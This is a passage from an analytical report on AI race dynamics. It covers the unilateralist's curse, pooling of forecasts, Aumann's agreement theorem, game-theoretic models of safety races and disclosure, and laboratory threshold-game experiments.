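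Kreps also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis, for example to see how a blockade might affect an opponent's domestic politics or how sanctions might lead to escalation. Each government would keep its own system, but if the systems used common methods, leaders might reach similar conclusions about where a move would lead. In her view, as crises speed up, "aligning forecasts becomes more important than aligning intentions". This is an unusually direct argument for a shared forecast, but it concerns how crises unfold. Governments might agree on that and still disagree about whether superintelligence was controllable.

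Most of the benefit in this argument comes from openness. A fast but secret programme would leave rivals as uncertain as a slow one and give them less time to find out more. Kreps recognises that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that does not. She suggests starting with partial measures, such as publishing test results and signs of how much computing power a project uses. She also acknowledges that governments could rely too heavily on shared simulations and so all make the same errors.

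Brundage believes that speed itself is dangerous. Companies already cut corners to keep up with competitors, and he expects the consequences to get much worse as AI grows more capable and armed forces adopt it. The Cold War balance became fairly stable only after years of developing ideas, holding talks and building confidence, but AI could change the strategic position within weeks or months. Brundage also worries about "flash wars", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone understands what is happening. Kreps's simulations would be little help in a conflict that moved faster than leaders could consult them.

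The two also expected very different timelines. Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who expects decades of uncertainty has more reason to want to shorten that period than someone who expects only a couple of years.

Clear information about a rival's progress could calm a state that is behind if the news is good, but it could also provoke an attack. A state that could see and predict its rival's progress might recognise the last moment at which sabotage or force could still work. In Bas and Coe's model, the watching state attacks when its rival seems close to success, and better information would help it choose that moment. Uncertainty can discourage an attack, because a government that still hopes to catch up has a reason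 to wait.

James Fearon argues in a 2025 chapter that a rival's AGI would be less dangerous than many governments suppose, because a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. The weaker state could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, choose its methods of attack at random, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the stronger state if missile defences became too good. An attacker trying to destroy every weapon at once could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If both governments accepted this, the one that was behind would expect to lose less by coming second and would have less reason to strike.

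Fearon's reassurance works only if leaders believe it. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations of AGI matter more for stability than its real capabilities, so even a false belief that a rival was about to gain an unstoppable weapon could lead to an attack. He advises the country leading the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is already nervous. But the US government has less influence over those beliefs than the companies and individuals promoting AGI, who can attract investment by describing it as revolutionary.

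## The unilateralist's curse: when one actor's judgment is enough

An actor can do great harm alone without fearing a rival or wanting to beat one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups whose members all want what is best for everyone but judge separately whether to take some action. If any member can carry it out alone, the one with the highest opinion of it decides for the group. The group therefore acts too often, even if nobody's judgment is biased. In one of the paper's examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one mentions it at a conference and the details soon become widely known.

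The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the winner's curse in auctions. Even if bidders overestimate an item's value only as often as they underestimate it, the winner is the highest bidder, who has probably overestimated it and paid too much.

In the model, an action has a true value, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each actor's estimate is that value plus a random error, and each acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor then wrongly acts only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. If *p* is this probability and *N* is the number of actors, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

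| Number of actors | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

When the true value is −1, the highest of five estimates is about 0.16 on average, and the highest of ten is about 0.54. Five actors would almost never miss a good action with a true value of +1, because all five would have to be too pessimistic at once.

Rendall and colleagues, who apply the curse to superintelligence, cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have built anything dangerous at the time. But if 72 actors could each take a step with a true value of −2, and each had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly taking it, the chance that at least one would take it would be 81 per cent.

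### Pooling estimates

If five actors share their estimates and all act on the average, their errors partly cancel out. With a true value of −1, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 58 per cent to about 1 per cent. A majority vote lowers it to 3 per cent. Even if all five adopted the estimate of one member picked at random, the chance would fall to 16 per cent, because only one estimate could lead to a mistake instead of five. A shared forecast can therefore reduce mistaken action even when it is no more accurate than each actor's own, though it helps far more if it combines independent judgments.

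These gains depend on the most optimistic actor accepting the average. If the other four accept it but the most optimistic one still acts on its own estimate, the chance of a wrong decision goes back up to 58 per cent. A forecast that persuaded every AI company except the most optimistic one might therefore not reduce the danger.

Pooling also helps less when actors make the same mistakes, as they may if they read the same papers and rely on the same safety tests. *Decision System Engineering*, a 2026 paper on how committees and other groups of judges make errors, gives the standard formula for this effect. If the errors of *k* judges each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*]. Adding judges cannot reduce this below σ²ρ. The table applies the formula to the five actors above.

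| Correlation between errors | At least one acts on its own estimate | All act on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Correlation makes separate decisions less dangerous, because the actors have fewer independent chances to go wrong, but it removes most of the benefit of pooling. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of actors pooling their judgments would get the decision wrong 8 per cent of the time.

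Governments and companies that consult AI models may run into this problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some answers may have been in the training data. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent working alone. If officials in Washington and Beijing found that their AI models agreed, that would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters.

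### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people trying to serve the common good. Under this principle, anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group would no longer be expected to act too often. They describe three ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. But they may not know who the others are, and the evidence itself may be dangerous to share. They may also still disagree after sharing everything they know.

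An actor can instead discount its own estimate without talking to anyone. It should ask what the action would be worth if every other actor had decided against it, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the discount for a case where the values of possible actions vary as much as the errors in estimating them. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54. An actor with an estimate of exactly 0.54 should expect a true value of only 0.27, since about half of a high estimate is likely to be error. Learning that the other actor had held back would lower the expected value to zero.

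With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. The chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 then falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while the chance that somebody takes one worth +1 falls only from nearly 100 per cent to 94 per cent. To set this threshold, each actor has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to use the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could often make such calculations in practice.

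The remaining option is for actors to defer to the group about what to do, even if they still disagree with its judgment. They could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and act accordingly. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in 1975.

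Laws may only move the problem to the level of countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to permit it. Deciding who should vote is also hard. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the ability to take an action because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among companies able to build the most advanced AI would leave out everyone who had judged the work too dangerous to begin.

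### Aumann's theorem

Ideally rational people should be able to end a disagreement by sharing their estimates. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities (those they would assign before seeing any evidence) and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. This holds even if the two have seen completely different evidence and never describe it to each other.

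To see why, imagine listing every situation that fits what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. If it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is 70 per cent, her estimate must be 70 per cent in every situation on the list. Somebody with her prior who knew only that one of these situations was real would therefore also say 70 per cent. By the same reasoning, somebody with Bob's prior who knew only this would give Bob's estimate. Since Alice and Bob have the same prior, these two people would give the same answer, so Alice's and Bob's estimates must be equal.

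Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Alice tosses it once and sees heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two in three. Bob tosses it once and sees tails, so he puts it at one in three. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one in two. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, they may need to exchange estimates several times, but they will still end up agreeing.

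Two people can know each other's estimates and still rationally disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely possibilities, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and an event happens in *a* and *d*. Alice can tell only whether the truth is in the pair *a* and *b* or the pair *c* and *d*, while Bob can tell only whether it is *d*. If the truth is *a*, Alice's estimate of the event's probability is one in two and Bob's is one in three. Each can work out the other's estimate, but Bob does not know that Alice knows his. If Alice told him that she did, Bob would realise that the truth was *a* or *b*, and he would move to one in two as well. Similarly, two governments whose spies had already reported each other's forecasts might still have to discuss them openly before either could learn all it should from the other's.

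Real experts respond to each other's estimates much less than ideally rational people would. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice gives them 90 per cent. If both were ideally rational and shared a prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to rise, on average, to 90 per cent after he heard hers. But in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics hardly changed their views after eight weeks of debate.

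Aaronson proved that the length of the conversation two people need to reach agreement need not depend on how much each of them knows, though he had first suspected that agreement might take too long. Roughly a thousand very short messages would bring them within 10 percentage points of each other nine times out of ten. Different priors are therefore a more likely obstacle than the length of the conversation. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration relied on different standards of evidence, so they may not have shared the common prior that the theorem assumes.

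Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, think most disagreement comes from chance influences on belief and from each person's assumption that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Aumann suggested that people who respect each other's opinions may still disagree because each suspects the other of a systematic bias, such as ignoring unwelcome evidence. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that they have different priors. In the AI debate, a sceptic may suspect that a worried researcher has been swayed by spending too long among worried people, and the researcher may suspect that the sceptic has a financial interest in playing down the risk.

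Cowen and Hanson also report that a version of the theorem applies when a group has common knowledge only of who holds the most extreme estimate. A company that everyone recognised as the most optimistic about a release would therefore have a reason to reconsider, even without knowing the others' exact estimates. But some philosophers question the theorem's assumptions. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that the usual case for common priors shows only that rational people use the same prior, not that they know what it is.

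Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, describe two people who each see the result of a separate coin toss and want to know whether the results match. Both say 50 per cent, so they agree immediately, but they would know the answer if they shared what they had seen. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when each person's information is less useful to someone who already has the other's. This condition might not hold for two laboratories if one knew about a flaw in a model and the other knew how to exploit it. If neither fact seemed alarming alone, the laboratories' forecasts could match while both missed the danger.

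### When any one actor can block a good step

The curse also works in reverse. If a treaty needs everyone's consent, the party with the lowest opinion of it decides for the rest. Suppose a joint pause in AI development would be worth +1, ten governments must all ratify it, and each makes the same kind of errors as before. Each government would wrongly refuse 16 per cent of the time, but the treaty would fail 82 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as a real example, although many of those reflect national interests as well as different estimates of the common good.

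*Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) models someone who needs several parties to approve a project, and finds that success depends on persuading the most reluctant one. An AI company or government that thinks the danger is very small is likely to be the first to release a risky model and the last to agree to a pause. In both cases, changing its mind could matter more than changing the average opinion.

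The principle of conformity applies here too, so a government about to be the only one to refuse should consider whether it has underestimated the treaty. A rule that let a large majority bring a pause into force would reduce the problem, but governments that voted against the pause could still keep developing AI.

### Dissenters and whistleblowers

A principle that discourages people from acting alone could also discourage those who turn out to be right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most of the other officials with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have stayed silent. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit to some embarrassment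 that their principle might also have required Galileo to obey the Church.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, adds Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler to the list. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, so a further principle of conformity would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have done more good than harm in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. They also suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than the ones who failed. One maverick who failed was Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

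In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that society often copes well with overconfident individuals. A chemist who finds a promising but possibly harmful molecule should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch dangers. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories.

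Irreversibility is another reason for caution. A company can usually recover if an employee wrongly warns the public that a model is dangerous, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copied it. Dissenting opinions also make pooled estimates more accurate if people form them independently, so a group that silenced its doubters would lose much of the benefit of pooling. Ellsberg's case suggests also asking a wider group, since the American public might have voted for the leak even though his colleagues would not have.

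### When the actors want different things

If the actors have different goals, better estimates may not help. Suppose the earlier action, with a true value of −1, also gives whoever carries it out a private benefit worth 2, and each actor cares about its own total. Each of five companies then wants to act 84 per cent of the time, and at least one almost certainly will. If they pool their estimates and act on the average, they will choose to act about 99 per cent of the time. They would correctly judge that acting benefits them, but it would harm everyone else.

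Such a case calls for changing the private benefit, for example through liability or regulation. Deferring to the group could make things worse for outsiders. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a criminal cartel that any of its bosses could destroy by withdrawing. The public is better off if each boss leaves whenever that seems best, without considering what the others think.

### Three candidate cases

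Publishing a hazardous scientific result fits the model well. Several researchers may make the same discovery, one publication is enough to release it, and publication can't be reversed. The harm depends little on who publishes. But a vote by outsiders is difficult to arrange, because they can't judge the danger properly unless someone tells them the result. Scientists with similar training may share blind spots, so a vote among them may be less reliable than it looks.

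Releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, resembles the unilateralist's curse in some ways. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them, run the model and often remove its safeguards. If several companies hold models with similar dangerous abilities, the least worried company can make those abilities available to everybody. Other features differ from the basic model of the curse. Companies' models differ, so the value of a release depends on which company releases its weights, and that company may gain customers or influence. The harm also depends on what is already public. In the basic model, each actor considers the action's full value, but a company that expects a rival to release a similar model next month may reasonably think its own release will make little difference.

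Starting a rival AI laboratory fits the model worst. Tan links the curse to founders who hurry because they believe that only they can be trusted to develop AI safely. As the model would predict, the person who founds a laboratory may well be the least worried. But the model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, and that one actor is enough to cause all the harm. A founder who thinks a new laboratory will be safer than the existing ones believes that it matters who acts. Each new laboratory can also add to the pressure to race, so the harm may grow with every new one.

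Founders may also err in the same direction, if they overrate themselves like the professors Cowen and Hanson describe. If five founders each believe their own laboratory is the safest, at least four are wrong. Averaging their opinions of AI's dangers would not correct this, because the mistake is in how they judge themselves.

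## When sharing information calms a race and when it speeds it up

People who want the same outcome usually make fewer mistakes if they pool what they know. But rivals can use shared information to compete harder, so the effect of a shared forecast depends partly on what it reveals. A company that learns a competitor is only a month behind may skip safety tests it would otherwise have run, and a government that learns it could build a weapon may start a programme it had thought hopeless.

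### The curse of too much information

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

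A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity, *e* | Importance of skill, μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
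|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. Each team then has an even chance of winning, so cutting corners risks spoiling a victory it might have had anyway. Once teams learn their own capabilities, weak ones cut corners to compensate, while strong ones can be careful. The stronger team still wins, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak.

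When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could overtake it with a level just below 0.5. The laggard would prefer that roughly even chance of success to losing, which it values at zero. The leader is secure only if it lowers its own safety to 0.3, because the laggard would then have to give up all precautions to win. That leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of at least *e* allows complete safety.

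If skill matters a great deal, two teams are more likely to be close in skill than to both be very weak, so public knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the first two rows. In the third row, where there is less enmity and little reward for skill, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to the state of ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. The protection this ignorance gave has weakened as companies have found methods that work and begun comparing their models on public tests. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), a general model of competitions, finds that contestants put in more total effort when they can see one another's efforts, for example on a public leaderboard.

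### When luck also matters

The highest score always wins in that model, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend it to two states racing for a dangerous military technology in which the state with the lower score sometimes wins. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

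1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20. In a decisive race, a state can therefore gain a lot by giving up a little safety.

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, because cutting corners would probably not change the result, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. In the paper's main illustration, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

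The balance changes because different states take risks under secrecy than under openness. When capabilities are public, near-equals take the greatest risks, and they quickly become more careful if luck starts to matter more, since a small cut in safety no longer improves their chances much. When capabilities are secret, the danger comes mainly from weak states that fear they are behind. Their chances hardly change when luck matters slightly more, so they remain reckless for longer. As in the earlier model, states that don't know their own capability take no more risk than states that do.

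The rivals cannot make an agreement in either model. Secrecy would also make an agreement harder to keep, because hidden capabilities make cheating harder to notice, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information can do more good when each state can make its restraint depend on the other's. Their case for secrecy in decisive races is therefore strongest when nobody expects an agreement.

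### Danger, nearness and rank

A forecast about AI can reveal how dangerous the technology is, how near it is, or who is ahead. Forecasts often combine these kinds of information, but each kind has a different effect in the models.

News of danger usually calms a race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states never choose less safety when disaster would be worse for them, whatever they know about each other's capabilities. A state also becomes less careful if its rival minds disaster less, because it expects the rival to cut corners. A warning that persuades only one side will therefore have a weaker effect than one that persuades both. In a race like the one Tan models, where each side assumes the other will deploy regardless, such a warning may have no effect.

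If bad news calms a race, good news might speed it up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competition between states, finds that making the riskiest technologies safer can encourage states to use them, which reduces or even reverses the benefit. A forecast that superintelligence is easier to control than people had feared could have a similar effect, even if the forecast is correct.

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that people respond to danger as strongly as they do in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option. In later exploratory analyses, people were more likely to choose it when they were behind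 or when their opponent had just chosen it. But each player risked only their own winnings, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a disaster that would harm everyone.

News that a technology is near tends to speed up a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states that expect fast and certain progress probably also see the race as decisive, which gives them more reason to cut corners. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States increased its spending enormously. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with confidence.

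A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon gives governments less reason to hurry if they also expect rivals to copy the winner's AI quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can make a race more dangerous. Their example in 2023 was excitement over language models, when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is now dated, because AI has since improved much faster than most experts expected. But a correct forecast of rapid progress could speed up a race just as much as hype.

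News about who is ahead can calm a race or speed it up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) cites earlier work in which firms compete hardest when they are close together. A forecast showing a wide gap might therefore discourage the laggard, while one showing a narrow gap might make both sides hurry. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard's response depends on its hostility as well as the gap. A laggard that is very hostile and fairly close to the leader gambles on unsafe technology to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A laggard that is weaker or less hostile avoids the risky technology unless it catches up.

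Based on these results, the safest forecast to share would focus on danger and include little about dates or rankings. Such a forecast is hard to write because the argument that AI is dangerous usually depends on the claim that it will soon be very powerful. Leaving out dates would also make a joint slowdown hard to plan, since governments need to know when to begin.

### A warning can reveal progress

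A company that publishes evidence of a dangerous capability also gives its rivals a reason to think it has built something advanced. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

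*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publication lets defenders reduce the risk of an accident, but a rival also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. The evidence makes the rival more afraid of an accident, but also makes it think the laboratory is probably advanced, which raises the value of catching up.

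In the paper's numerical example, 70 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and a rival gains by speeding up if it thinks the laboratory reporting the finding is more than 60 per cent likely to be advanced. If every laboratory published its findings, the rival would therefore always speed up. When reporting is voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose the most when a rival speeds up. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress. It speeds up after only some warnings, because if it always did, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

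Rewards for publishing, such as a subsidy or good publicity, lead to more warnings but also make the rival more likely to speed up in response. The table compares several rewards with a world in which nobody can send a warning, where the chance of an accident is 3.6 per cent. To put the size of the rewards in context, an advanced laboratory loses 3 if the rival speeds up.

| Outside reward for a warning | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) |
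|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

A moderate reward helps, but a large one makes warnings do more harm than good. Adding a confidential channel that lets laboratories inform defenders but not the rival works best. Some advanced laboratories then report privately instead of staying silent. Although confidential reports in this example reach fewer defenders than public ones, the same reward reduces accidents more than six times as much with the channel as without it.

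Ding also proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if protection from that accident is all that laboratories gain from them. A laboratory that would itself be harmed by the accident will issue a warning only if the protection outweighs the extra danger from a faster rival. The guarantee can fail if the laboratory also gains publicity, or if the warning protects its own customers while the faster rival endangers other people.

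Public records do not show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but the evidence that companies react to news of progress is clearer. According to Ding, OpenAI said it started a targeted effort on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### When everyone relies on the same forecast

A public forecast can also do harm by being too influential. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large group of people who each want to act on the truth but also to match what the others do. Everyone sees the same public forecast, and each person also has a private estimate.

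Suppose a public forecast puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10 per cent, while an official's own evidence suggests 30 per cent. The official might settle on 20 per cent. But the other officials have seen the forecast and not this evidence, so their estimates are probably closer to 10 per cent on average. They will also expect one another's estimates to be close to 10 per cent. The more the officials want to match one another, the closer to the forecast they will all act, even if they privately doubt it.

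Let α be the precision of the public forecast and β the precision of each private estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. If *r* is the weight people put on matching others, the weight they give to the public forecast is

α / [α + (1 − *r*)β].

The public forecast's accuracy alone would justify a weight of α/(α + β). When the two sources are equally precise and *r* is 0.75, people give the forecast a weight of 80 per cent instead of 50. Any mistake in it then affects everyone, while private mistakes differ from person to person. The table shows the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth when *r* is 0.75 and private estimates have a precision of 1.

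| Precision of the public forecast | Error when people want to match others | Error if they weighed both sources by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A poor public forecast can therefore be worse than none, but a good one helps even when people rely on it too much. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds in a wider class of models that wanting to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and their combined behaviour more volatile.

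Morris and Shin had central banks in mind, and many readers took their result as an argument for disclosing less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that their model mostly supports openness. Making a public forecast slightly more precise does harm only if α/β, its precision relative to what a typical individual already knows, is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which is never more than one-eighth. Central banks' forecasts are usually more precise than that. When a public forecast is as precise as an individual's own information, having it is always better than having none.

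In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these points but noted that a public forecast must be more precise to be useful when people care mostly about matching one another. It is better than none only if α/β is above 2*r* − 1, so if *r* is 0.95 it must be more than 90 per cent as precise as a private estimate. They also pointed out that the original model assumes independent errors. If people already share a mistaken view, a public forecast that repeats it may do more harm than a less precise one with different errors. In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) found that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger if the central bank also acts on its information, as a government publishing an AI forecast probably would.

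For AI, the answer may depend on what is being forecast. Nobody has precise private knowledge of whether humans could control a superintelligence, so even a rough public estimate could easily pass Svensson's test. But a leading company may know far more than the public about when its next model will arrive, because it can already test that model internally. A public forecast of dates is therefore more likely to displace better private information.

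Morris and Shin's model is only partly comparable to an AI race, because people matching each other produces no overall gain in the model, while joint restraint in a race can greatly benefit both sides. If a public forecast leads both sides to expect restraint, their strong reaction to it could be useful even if the forecast is imprecise. The same reaction would be dangerous if the forecast led each side to expect the other to race.

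### Why rivals might not believe a forecast

Many of the people who know the most about AI also stand to gain from influencing what others believe. A company can attract investors by exaggerating its progress and avoid regulation by playing down the danger. It might also exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep out smaller competitors. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics of proposals to slow AI development, who argue that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Governments have mixed motives too, since even a government that plans to race would like its rival to hold back.

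These motives give a rival a reason to discount a forecast even if it is accurate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a theory in which statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker can convey information only when the speaker's and listener's interests are similar enough. A record of reliable behaviour, a reputation to protect and repeated dealings can make such statements more believable. An AI forecaster can build a record on short-term questions, but superforecasters and AI experts have been about equally accurate on those, so such a record may not settle whom to trust about extinction.

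Exaggeration can also provoke the competition it was meant to discourage. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to convince the United States that it had fallen too far behind to compete. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But the Soviet Union could not have proved a false boast, and an honest count would have revealed its weakness to an enemy.

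Evidence that a rival can check for itself is more persuasive than a promise or a boast. For instance, a company could let outsiders repeat the test in which its AI system behaved dangerously. But in Ding's model, the rival fully believes the verified danger and sometimes speeds up anyway, because it also learns about the company's progress.

A warning is easier to believe if it hurts the person giving it. A company that delays a profitable release gives stronger evidence of concern than one that publishes an alarming essay and releases its model on schedule. Rivals still have to decide whether the delay was for safety, since a delay caused by an unfinished product or a chip shortage would look much the same from outside.

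Independent evaluators could help with both exaggeration and silence. Ding recommends comparing companies' public warnings with confidential records of all their safety tests, held by an oversight body or outside evaluator. This would show which findings companies had chosen not to publish. In his example, the rival would speed up every time if every finding were published. Confidential records avoid that problem, but a government that cannot see them has to trust whoever holds them. Neither Chinese nor American officials would have much reason to trust an evaluator that answered only to the other's government.

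## Laboratory games and role-play exercises

Models of AI races calculate what rational players would do. Economists and psychologists have had real people play related games, usually for small sums of money. In many of these experiments, designed with climate change in mind, a group must make a joint sacrifice to avoid a disaster that would hurt every member. A joint AI slowdown could pose much the same problem if humans would lose control of AI above some level of capability and nobody knew what that level was.

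### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student began with €31 but could spend only €11 of it, so that nobody would lose money overall. They could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each of the ten members 5 cents, but if the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, but they were not binding.

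Ten groups played each of four versions. The spin of a wheel determined any uncertain values after the students had bought their chips, with every value in the range equally likely.

| Threshold | Loss per person in a disaster | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
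| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

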